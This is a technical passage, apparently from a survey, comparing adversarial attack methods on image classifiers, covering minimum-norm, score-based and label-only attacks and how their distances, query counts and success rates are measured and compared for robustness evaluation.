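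If the classifier's scores change continuously, the smallest misclassifying change ends on the decision boundary. If the wrong class were clearly ahead at the end point, the attack could move slightly back towards the original and still cause an error. A perfect minimum-norm attack therefore always produces a margin of zero. With two classes, the loss at this point is 0.69. With ten classes, the true class has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 when it ties for first place, so the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30.

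### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replace the misclassification constraint with a penalty. The untargeted version of their ℓ2 attack is

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(m, −κ),

where m is the margin at x + δ, and c and κ are constants. With κ = 0, the usual setting, the penalty shrinks as the margin falls and disappears once the classifier is wrong.

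In the linear example of the first section, the margin starts at 1 and falls by 5 for each unit of distance towards the boundary. The attack's objective after moving a distance t in that direction is t² + c(1 − 5t), which is lowest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at a distance of 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and fails. With c = 0.08 or more, it stops at the boundary, 0.2 away.

In a network, too large a c can also make the perturbation larger than necessary, because the first steps then mainly reduce the margin and barely account for distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that causes a misclassification. On 70% of inputs, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best c.

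The search takes a lot of computation because each value of c requires a new run of up to 10,000 iterations. No single value works for all inputs. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best c for different MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

The attack represents each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjusts w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 because tanh lies between −1 and 1. Clipping the pixels after each step would also keep them in range, but it can disrupt optimisers that use momentum.

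The choice of penalty affects distance even when it doesn't affect success. Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 MNIST images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The attack succeeded on every image with both a logit-based penalty and one based on cross-entropy, but the average ℓ2 distance was about a quarter larger with cross-entropy (4.35 versus 3.47).

### DeepFool's flat approximation

DeepFool, which steps repeatedly to a flat approximation of the boundary, needs no constant c. For a linear two-class classifier with score f(x) and weight vector w, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

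δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

In the linear example this gives the (−0.12, −0.16) of the first section. With more classes, the attack computes the distance to the boundary with each wrong class k,

|f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖,

and moves to the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure it crosses the boundary. In the example, the output is at a distance of 0.204 and the loss is 0.70.

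On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and produced a change whose ℓ2 norm was 2.3% of the image's. An older penalty method took over 50 seconds per image and produced a change of 2.4%.

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, not from the original input. If the first step goes in a poor direction, later steps don't correct for it by moving back towards the original, and the search stops at the first misclassification.

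The choice of attack affects the measured distance more on some networks than on others. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.150 for DeepFool and 0.145 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the medians were 0.958 and 0.605, so an evaluator who relied on DeepFool would overestimate the median distance by more than half.

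An attack's implementation can also affect the distances it achieves. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool and reported an average distance of 0.85 on CIFAR-10, five times that of their own attack. Rony and colleagues used a public version of DeepFool on a network of the same design and got an average of 0.18, 16% above the Carlini–Wagner attack's. A difference in the code is the most likely explanation, so the fivefold gap is poor evidence about DeepFool itself.

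### Following the boundary

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, corrects DeepFool's drift. In each iteration it approximates the boundary by a plane, as DeepFool does, and finds two points on that plane, the one nearest to the current point and the one nearest to the original input. It then moves to a weighted average of the two. The weight on the second point is

α = d₁ / (d₁ + d₂), up to a fixed maximum,

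where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the current point and the original from the plane. When the current point is already close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays where its approximation is accurate.

Whenever FAB finds an error, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so later errors tend to be closer. At the end, it searches the line between the original and the best error for the point where the two leading scores are equal. If the best error in the linear example is at a distance of 0.26, where the score is −0.3, and the score at the original is 1, linear interpolation gives a score of zero at 0.26 × 1/1.3 = 0.2, which is the boundary. On a real network, linear interpolation only approximates the score, and Croce and Hein repeat the calculation three times.

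FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change its output. Very large logits are therefore much less of a problem for FAB than for PGD with cross-entropy.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* introduced the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the classifier already puts in another class, such as a photograph of a cat when the original shows a dog. A binary search of up to ten steps between the two images finds a point close to the classifier's decision boundary. The attack then moves along the boundary towards the original. Each step gets as close to the original as it can while staying on the estimated boundary, within the valid pixel range and within a small trust region where the estimate should hold.

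Starting far from the original input helps when gradients near it are misleading. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the median ℓ2 distance was 1.15 for this attack and 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the medians were almost equal, at 0.72 and 0.75.

### Shrinking and expanding the radius

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) use projection, but with a radius that changes during the run. Rony and colleagues designed DDN for the ℓ2 norm. Each iteration takes a gradient step that raises the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the perturbation to the current radius. The radius shrinks by 5% if the previous point was misclassified and grows by 5% otherwise.

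In the linear example, the gradient gives the right direction immediately, so only the radius has to adjust. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the radius starts at 1 and falls to 0.2034 by iteration 33. The next radius, 0.1932, is too small to cause an error, so the radius grows to 0.2029, which does cause one. A 5% cut followed by a 5% increase leaves 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975 of the radius, so each successful radius is 0.25% smaller than the last. By iteration 45, the smallest distance found is 0.2004.

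This is much faster than searching for c. On ImageNet, DDN with 100 iterations attacked 1,000 images in about ten minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours. DDN's average distance was also shorter, 0.38 against 0.47, although DDN failed on 0.4% of the images and the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on none. On MNIST, DDN's average distance after 100 iterations was 4% longer than the Carlini–Wagner attack reached with about 54,000 gradient computations.

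FMN extends the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, made several changes:

- Until FMN finds its first error, it sets the radius to the current perturbation size plus the margin divided by the size of its gradient. This is DeepFool's distance estimate, and in the linear example it gives 0.2 immediately.
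- After that, the radius shrinks or grows by a percentage that falls towards 0.01% during the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary.
- The perturbation may be smaller than the radius. DDN always stretches it to the full radius, which works badly in norms that favour changes to only a few pixels.
- The gradient step lowers the margin instead of raising the cross-entropy, which avoids the rounding problem of the previous section.

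### How FMN compares

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four earlier attacks on seven networks, using 1,000 test images for each dataset. They gave each attack 1,000 queries per run and kept each image's best result across several settings and starting points. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance on two adversarially trained networks. The query columns show how many queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the distance it reached at 1,000 queries.

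| Attack | MNIST distance | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.22 | 799 | 0.67 | 67 |
| FAB | 1.36 | 60 | 0.66 | 18 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 1.34 | 24 | 0.63 | 22 |
| DDN | 1.71 | 136 | 0.64 | 13 |
| FMN | 1.23 | 94 | 0.61 | 28 |

FMN finds the shortest distances on both networks but is not the fastest to converge on either. The query counts favour attacks that converge early, even to a longer distance. On the MNIST network, the Brendel–Bethge attack needed only 24 queries to get within 10% of its final distance, but that distance was 9% longer than FMN's.

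FMN's advantage is clearer in other norms. Under ℓ1, its median distance on the CIFAR-10 network was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for Brendel–Bethge and 4.79 for FAB. It converged in 48 queries, compared with 674 for Brendel–Bethge and 124 for FAB. FMN is also less sensitive to its settings. When each attack had to use one setting for all images, the Brendel–Bethge attack's median on the MNIST network rose from 8 changed pixels to 152, while FMN's rose from 9 to 33.

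FMN does not always find the smallest perturbations. On another MNIST network, DDN reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for FMN. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images slow FMN's first steps on this network. FAB's median on the same network was 2.97, nearly four times DDN's, so a single minimum-norm attack can badly overestimate a network's robustness.

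### Tuning FMN to each model

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) let the user change FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. They tried 12 combinations of these parts on each of 12 robust models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. For each combination, they used 32 trials of Bayesian optimisation to look for the settings that gave the smallest median ℓ∞ perturbation, with the results of earlier trials guiding the choice of the next settings. They then tested the best combinations on 1,000 separate images.

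The combination that ranked first in tuning beat the original FMN on every model, lowering robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more at the standard budgets. That combination used the DLR loss on all nine CIFAR-10 models. Mura and colleagues attribute this to the DLR loss being less sensitive to the scale of the logits, which makes a good step size easier to find.

The comparison with APGD is much closer. Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN beat APGD on 10 of the 12 models, but for CIFAR-10 this counts whichever of three tuned combinations did best on the test images. With only the combination that ranked first in tuning, FMN lowered robust accuracy more than the better of two APGD versions on seven models, equally on one and less on four. Most differences were below one percentage point, or ten images. Tuned FMN is therefore about as strong as APGD at a single budget, and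 it also gives a distance for every image.

### Confidence at the price of distance

The constant κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack controls how far the wrong class must lead. With κ above zero, the penalty keeps falling as the margin falls, until the margin reaches −κ. In the linear example, the attack must then move the input a distance of (1 + κ)/5, if c is large enough.

| κ | ℓ2 distance | Margin | Loss |
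|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | −1.5 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −4 | 4.02 |

With no limit on distance, all four settings succeed 100% of the time, counting the first as just across the boundary. With κ = 1.5, the attack produces the same output as the fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.5. If a paper reports only "the Carlini–Wagner attack" and its success rate, readers therefore can't tell whether the outputs are narrow or confident errors, a difference that also matters when training a detector on them.

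Carlini and Wagner used κ to make adversarial examples that transfer. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked one and tested the resulting examples on the other. The share that also fooled the second network rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, reaching that rate required κ = 40. At κ = 20, the loss on the attacked network is at least 20, compared with at most 2.30 at the decision boundary.

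κ is measured in logits, whose scale can differ greatly between networks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the absolute values of the ten logits added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. A κ of 20 is therefore extreme for the ordinary network but small for the distilled one. Comparing the attack's outputs across networks requires their distances from the original inputs as well as κ.

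### Turning one kind of attack into the other

The conversion that takes the least computation is a line search between the original input and a fixed-budget attack's output. In the linear example, that output is 0.5 away. Halving the distance to 0.25 still gives an error, but 0.125 and 0.1875 do not. Testing 0.219 gives an error again, so the boundary lies between 0.1875 and 0.219. The search needs only predicted labels, not gradients, but it keeps the direction the attack chose. In a network, the direction that raises the loss most at a large budget may not be the direction of the nearest error, so the change it finds can be larger than the smallest misclassifying change.

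A more thorough conversion searches over the budget and repeats the whole attack each time, which lets the direction change. Mura and colleagues did this with APGD on 128 CIFAR-10 images, starting each image at a budget of 16/255, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure, and stopping after five runs. With the cross-entropy loss, this took 18 seconds and gave a median distance of 0.054. Tuned FMN took about 5 seconds, not counting the tuning, and gave 0.053. Five runs locate each distance only to within 1/255, or about 0.004, so the difference in distance is too small to be informative, and FMN's advantage here is speed.

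The search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget would succeed at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. But a real attack can get stuck and fail at the larger budget, which wrongly sends the search to even larger ones.

APGD_min, by Scionis and colleagues, avoids the repeated runs by adjusting the radius during a single run. It keeps APGD's gradient updates but changes the radius by FMN's rule, shrinking it towards the smallest successful distance so far after a success and expanding it after a failure. It also scales the step size with the radius.

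To convert a minimum-norm attack into a fixed-budget one, the attacker has to move the input beyond the decision boundary. The attacker can raise κ or fix FMN's radius at ε, which turns FMN into a form of PGD that lowers the margin. Stretching a minimum-norm perturbation to length ε takes even less computation. In the linear example, multiplying (−0.12, −0.16) by 2.5 gives exactly the fixed-budget result. In a network, the stretched perturbation may not match that result and may even cross back into the correct class.

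### Distance or loss

The main practical advantage of minimum-norm attacks is that one run gives robust accuracy at every budget, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each. If the distances for four inputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.3 and 25% at 0.5. Distances are also easier to compare across classifiers than losses are. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every distance to the boundary unchanged, but in the linear example it raises the fixed-budget loss from 1.70 to 15.

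Fixed-budget attacks have the strongest case when the budget is known in advance, because they can run every iteration at that size. Rony and colleagues also describe the fixed-budget problem as easier than finding the smallest misclassifying change. But attacks that look for the smallest change can do better even then. Pintor and colleagues compared one such attack, FMN, with plain PGD at fixed budgets on two ImageNet networks and three norms. FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six tests, by 4 to 9 percentage points, and tied in the other.

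Fixed-budget attacks also measure how wrong the classifier can become. A minimum-norm attack returns the same distance for any two classifiers whose boundaries are equally far from the input, even though the wrong class's lead may keep growing up to the limit of the budget in one and exist only in a thin region just past the boundary in the other.

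## Attacks that learn only from the classifier's answers

The attacks in the previous two sections need the classifier's weights, which the operator of an online service normally keeps private. An outsider can still query the classifier, and the number of queries is then the main measure of the attacker's effort. Score-based attacks use the scores of all classes, while decision-based attacks, often called hard-label attacks, use only the predicted label.

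### What one query reveals

The linear classifier from the first section has the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, with s = 1 at the original input. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 changes s from 1 to 0.97, so if the classifier returns scores, one query shows that the slope in x₁ is 3. A second query gives the slope in x₂, which completes the gradient. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so measuring each gradient this way would take 150,528 queries. Practical attacks instead measure slopes in random directions or change many pixels at once.

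If the classifier returns only labels, both queries return +1, and so does every other input within an ℓ2 distance of 0.2. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that the label usually changes only when an input moves across or near the decision boundary, so the search has to stay near the boundary. At the boundary, a small step in any direction gives one label if it lowers the score and the other if it raises it, so the label shows the sign of the slope in that direction but not its size.

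Losing the size matters less than one might expect. Suppose an attacker tests q random directions at right angles to each other and combines the answers into an estimate of the gradient. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures the quality of the estimate, with 1 for a perfect match. With scores, its average is q/d, where d is the number of coordinates. With labels at the boundary, Xu and colleagues derive an average of

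(2/π · (q − 1) + 1) / d.

For 100 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, this gives 3.3% with scores and 2.1% with labels. On the larger image above, labels give only 0.04%. Using labels keeps about two thirds of the alignment, but only at the boundary, and the attack needs more queries to find the boundary again after each step. A binary search between a correctly classified and a misclassified input locates the boundary to about a thousandth of the distance between them in ten queries.

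### Square Attack

Square Attack, the score-based member of AutoAttack, searches within a fixed budget and does not estimate gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use the margin to judge each change. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square patch at a random position, and set the shift of each colour channel to +ε or −ε throughout the patch.
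3. Query the classifier. Keep the new patch if the margin is the lowest so far, and otherwise undo it.
4. Stop if the classifier is wrong or the queries have run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The patches first cover 5% of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 224 × 224 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, their sides go from 50 pixels to 3.

In the linear example with ε = 0.2, the attack might start at a perturbation of (0.2, 0.2), where the score is 2.4. Changing the first coordinate to −0.2 lowers the score to 1.2, so the attack keeps the change. Changing the second coordinate to −0.2 lowers the score to −0.4, so the classifier makes an error and the attack stops. The attack has reached the same point as FGSM without computing a gradient.

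Square patches suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters at every position of the image. More of these filter positions fit entirely inside a square than inside a long rectangle of the same area. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries at ε = 0.05 with square patches, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

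The attack stops at the first point it finds with a negative margin. A small patch late in the run changes the margin only slightly, so the loss is usually barely higher than it would be at a margin of zero. The perturbation is still as large as the budget allows, because almost every pixel value has moved by the full ε. The number of queries is therefore the best sign of how hard the input was to attack. An evaluator who wants a high loss can remove the stopping rule and use the remaining queries to lower the margin further.

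### The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

A label-only attack cannot use the classifier's loss to guide its search, so it starts with a misclassified input and shrinks the perturbation. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which begins with an image of random noise that the classifier mislabels. In each iteration, the attack tries a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image constant. If the result is still misclassified, it tries a small step towards the original. It adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them leave the image misclassified, a sign that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. The attack has converged when the steps towards the original are almost zero.

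The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails, although a failed step also says something about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses both kinds of answer. Each iteration has three stages:

- A binary search between the current misclassified point and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
- The attack queries points around it in random directions, adds up the directions that gave a wrong label and subtracts those that gave the right one. The sum estimates the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The first iteration uses 100 directions, and the number grows with the square root of the iteration count.
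- The attack moves in the estimated direction, first trying a step equal to the current distance from the original divided by the square root of the iteration count. It halves the step until the result is misclassified.

In the linear example, suppose the attack starts at the perturbation (−0.5, 0). The binary search brings it to (−0.33, 0). If the direction estimate is exact, a step of 0.33 leads to (−0.53, −0.27), where the loss is 1.84. The next binary search moves back towards the original and stops at (−0.2, −0.1), with a loss of 0.69 and a distance of 0.224. One more iteration brings the distance to 0.208, close to the minimum of 0.2. In each iteration, the step raises the loss, and the binary search then lowers it again while shortening the distance.

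HopSkipJump starts from an input that is already misclassified, so it cannot use the first success as a stopping point. It runs until it uses up its queries or iterations, and always finishes just past the decision boundary. Additional queries therefore bring the adversarial example closer to the original input but leave the loss about the same. With Square Attack, additional queries cause more inputs to be misclassified, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays the same.

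Without a limit on distance, HopSkipJump would have a success rate of 100% as soon as it found a starting point. Chen and colleagues therefore count an output as a success only if its distance is below a threshold. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise say an attack fails if it finds no example within the perturbation limit before the queries run out.

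Some label-only attacks do not estimate gradients. RayS, which works with the ℓ∞ norm, searches only directions whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. It flips the signs for large blocks of pixels, then for smaller ones, and keeps a flip if it reduces the distance to the boundary. In the linear example, the direction (1, −1) reaches the boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 1. Flipping the first sign reduces this to 1/7, the smallest possible.

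Liu and colleagues prove that sign-flipping searches of this kind approach the direction of FGSM if they have enough queries. Trying sign patterns purely at random would be impractical. If the unknown constant in their bound is set to 1, the search must try about 1.5 × 10¹³ patterns to have an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image. Flipping whole blocks makes the search practical, because neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign. An attack can also usually succeed without the whole gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the correct signs for the 20–30% of coordinates with the largest gradients were enough for success rates above 70%.

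### Distance and success against queries

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and with Opt. Opt measures the distance to the boundary along a direction, then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance for 100 ImageNet images on a 50-layer ResNet.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
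| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

A distance of 36.86 means that each pixel value typically changes by 24 steps on the 0–255 scale, while 0.84 means a change of about half a step. The ranking of the two older attacks depends on how many queries are allowed. Opt's distance is less than half the Boundary Attack's at 5,000 queries but almost twice as large at 20,000.

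The Boundary Attack takes far longer than this to converge. Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million predictions per image on ResNet-50, compared with 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Boundary Attack's final median distance was about a third shorter than that of the Carlini–Wagner attack with default settings, and 15% longer than DeepFool's. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore match gradient attacks, but may need a lot of time. Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, so 20,000 queries would have taken 11 minutes and 1.2 million about 11 hours.

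Newer attacks need far fewer queries, mostly because they start with more information or search a smaller space. Xu and colleagues tested their own attacks and 13 earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows mean ℓ2 distances for some of these attacks on the Inception-v4 network. Sign-OPT succeeds Opt and needs fewer queries per direction, and ARS-OPT adds momentum to Sign-OPT. Prior-OPT comes from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), and PARS-OPT combines Prior-OPT's approach with ARS-OPT's momentum.

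| Attack | Additional help | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 26.31 | 11.65 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 23.27 | 8.79 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT-S | smaller search space | 25.02 | 10.38 | 3.92 |
| Prior-OPT | two substitute models | 13.42 | 4.49 | 3.12 |
| PARS-OPT | two substitute models | 9.91 | 4.41 | 3.05 |

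Momentum alone does not help on this network, where ARS-OPT falls slightly behind Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. It does help on a Swin Transformer, where the distance at 10,000 queries is 7.21 for ARS-OPT and 9.90 for Sign-OPT. The smaller search space has 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203, so a direction estimated from the same number of labels aligns much better with the gradient inside that space. Substitute models give the biggest early advantage, but not every attacker has them.

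These figures are useful for comparing attacks within each table, but not between tables. HopSkipJump's mean of 11.65 at 10,000 queries looks much worse than the median of 2.30 that Chen and colleagues measured at 5,000, but the two experiments used different networks, images and image sizes. A few very difficult images can also raise a mean without affecting the median.

Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and counted an attack as successful if its distance was below √(0.001 · d), which is about 12 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's success rate rose only from 15.2% to 19.4%. With the same two substitute models, Prior-OPT's rose from 50.1% to 73.4% and PARS-OPT's from 48.7% to 78.8%, so which of these two is better again depends on the query limit.

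Average query counts can also mislead, because they usually cover only successful attacks. On Inception v3 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA-DCT, another score-based attack, averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of images within 10,000 queries, while Square Attack failed on 7.1%. Square Attack's average therefore includes many hard images that SimBA-DCT's leaves out. On the images where these two attacks and a third all succeeded, SimBA-DCT averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

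### When success rates are comparable

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks that do not use the classifier's weights, gives three conditions that an attack can be required to meet to count as a success: the classifier gives a wrong label, the attack uses no more than q queries, and the perturbation is no larger than ε in a given norm. Papers differ in which of these conditions they impose, so two success rates are comparable only if the conditions, q, ε and the norm are the same.

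Their example compares two untargeted, score-based attacks on Inception v3. Square Attack has a reported success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM has one of 100%. The higher rate doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger, because ZO-ADMM only had to produce a wrong label, while Square Attack also had to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 5.

The details of this example are not quite right. Mahmood and Rathbun's results table gives ZO-ADMM a success rate of 98%, and the Square Attack paper's 7.1% failure rate implies a success rate of 92.9%. Mahmood and Rathbun also list Square Attack as having no query limit, although Andriushchenko and colleagues stopped it at 10,000 queries. Correcting these errors strengthens the argument, because Square Attack then worked under two limits that, by Mahmood and Rathbun's account, ZO-ADMM did not have.

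The choice of limit can matter more than the choice of attack. On the same network, Square Attack succeeds on 99.7% of images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but on 92.9% with the ℓ2 budget. On a CIFAR-10 network, about 70% of HopSkipJump's outputs were within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate. Reporting only the 70% rate would hide this twentyfold difference. Even equal query counts may be misleading if, as in *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), some queries are more problematic for the attacker than others.

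### When queries beat gradients

An attacker who has the weights can also compute every score and label, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best query-based one. If a query-based attack finds more errors than a gradient attack within the same budget, the gradient attack has missed some. The most likely reason for a large gap is that the gradients were misleading.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found such a gap on an MNIST network adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget. They tested it with ℓ2 budgets instead, giving each query-based attack up to 10,000 queries. The table shows robust accuracy.

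| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

An evaluator who relied on PGD with 100 starts would report 36.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.5, when the true value is at most 2.4%. PGD keeps finding more errors as the number of starts grows, which suggests that the gradients point in the wrong direction from most starting points. The pattern was even clearer on an MNIST network defended with logit squeezing, where PGD left 70.6% robust accuracy with one start and 5.0% with 10,000, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.6%.

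SignHunter's results show that a query-based attack can also fail badly. It uses the classifier's scores, but it tries only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 spread over 784 pixels, that amount is just 0.089, and the attack cannot concentrate the budget on the pixels that matter most.

Label-only attacks are also unaffected by the scale of the logits. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, FGSM failed completely against defensive distillation, which makes the logits extreme, but the Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples. The median distance to them was 8% larger than on an ordinary network for MNIST and 52% larger for CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have helped slightly on CIFAR-10, but far less than FGSM's failure suggested. On a distilled MNIST network, Chen and colleagues reached a success rate of 86% with 1,000 queries and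 99% with 50,000, at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3.

Black-box attacks can also beat white-box attacks on networks without any defence. Lee and Chandrakasan saw one do so on a small CIFAR-10 network trained without a penalty on large weights.

A small gap between black-box and white-box results is weaker evidence of misleading gradients than a large one. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 50 runs of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries each left 88.25% robust accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result. On a TRADES network, Square Attack was slightly stronger, leaving 92.58% compared with 93.33%. Each method probably missed a few errors that the other could find, but their close agreement is good evidence that these networks are robust at this budget.

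Query-based attacks are a less reliable check when the decision boundary is hard to locate. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against a defence that classifies random points around the input and takes a majority vote, so the label near the boundary can change from one query to the next. The attack was unstable until they made its binary search less precise. It then succeeded on 82% of inputs with 2,000 queries at an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.3. They also warn that label-only attacks may fail if the classifier returns "unknown" whenever its confidence is low. These attacks need labels near the boundary, which such a classifier doesn't provide, but an attacker with the weights could still compute the underlying scores.

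## Comparing attacks across all perturbation sizes

Under the same norm, the attack that is stronger at one budget can be weaker at another. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single budget. Drawing it requires only the smallest distance at which the attack caused an error on each input, because robust accuracy at any budget is the share of inputs whose distance is larger than that budget. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy. A stronger attack makes the curve fall at smaller budgets.

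### From the curve to a score

Suppose attack A needs distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four correctly classified inputs, and attack B needs 2, 4, 6 and 8. Without a limit on size, both have a success rate of 100%. Their curves differ:

| Budget | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under A | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Robust accuracy under B | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |

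Up to a budget of 4, the area under the curve is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5 for A and 3.5 for B. A smaller area means a stronger attack, but only if both attacks are run on the same classifier. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the area also depends on clean accuracy. An attack that needs a distance of 2 on every correctly classified input gives an area of 1 if clean accuracy is 50% and 1.8 if it is 90%.

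AttackBench therefore rescales the area. For each input, it takes the smallest distance that any attack in its pool found, and draws the best curve from these distances. The optimality score is

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the best curve),

where ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. In the example, A is the better attack on every input, so its curve is also the best curve, and ε₀ = 4. A scores (4 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.5) = 1 and B scores (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.33.

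The same score can be computed from the distances. Each correctly classified input contributes ε₀ minus its distance, or nothing if the distance is larger than ε₀. The total is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 for A and 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2 for B, so the ratio is again 0.33. B needs twice A's distance on every input but scores a third, so the score is not a ratio of distances. B would also score 0.33 if it failed completely on the last three inputs, because every distance of 4 or more contributes nothing.

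This form also shows that the score depends heavily on the hardest input, which alone sets ε₀. If we add a fifth input on which both attacks need a distance of 20, A collects 70 and B collects 60, so B's score rises to 0.86 even though nothing has changed on the first four inputs. High scores can therefore hide sizeable differences in distance when a few inputs are very hard to attack.

The formula does not include the loss. In the linear example of the first section, a line search brings the fixed-budget result back to the boundary, which lowers the loss from 1.70 to 0.69, and the attack scores 1. An attack that can reach the boundary but cannot go beyond it also scores 1. An evaluator would need a second curve, showing the average worst loss at each budget, to tell the two attacks apart.

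### AttackBench's results

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, using all 10,000 test images, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images. Every attack was limited to 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. Most attacks use two passes per iteration, a forward pass to compute the scores and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so they get 1,000 iterations.

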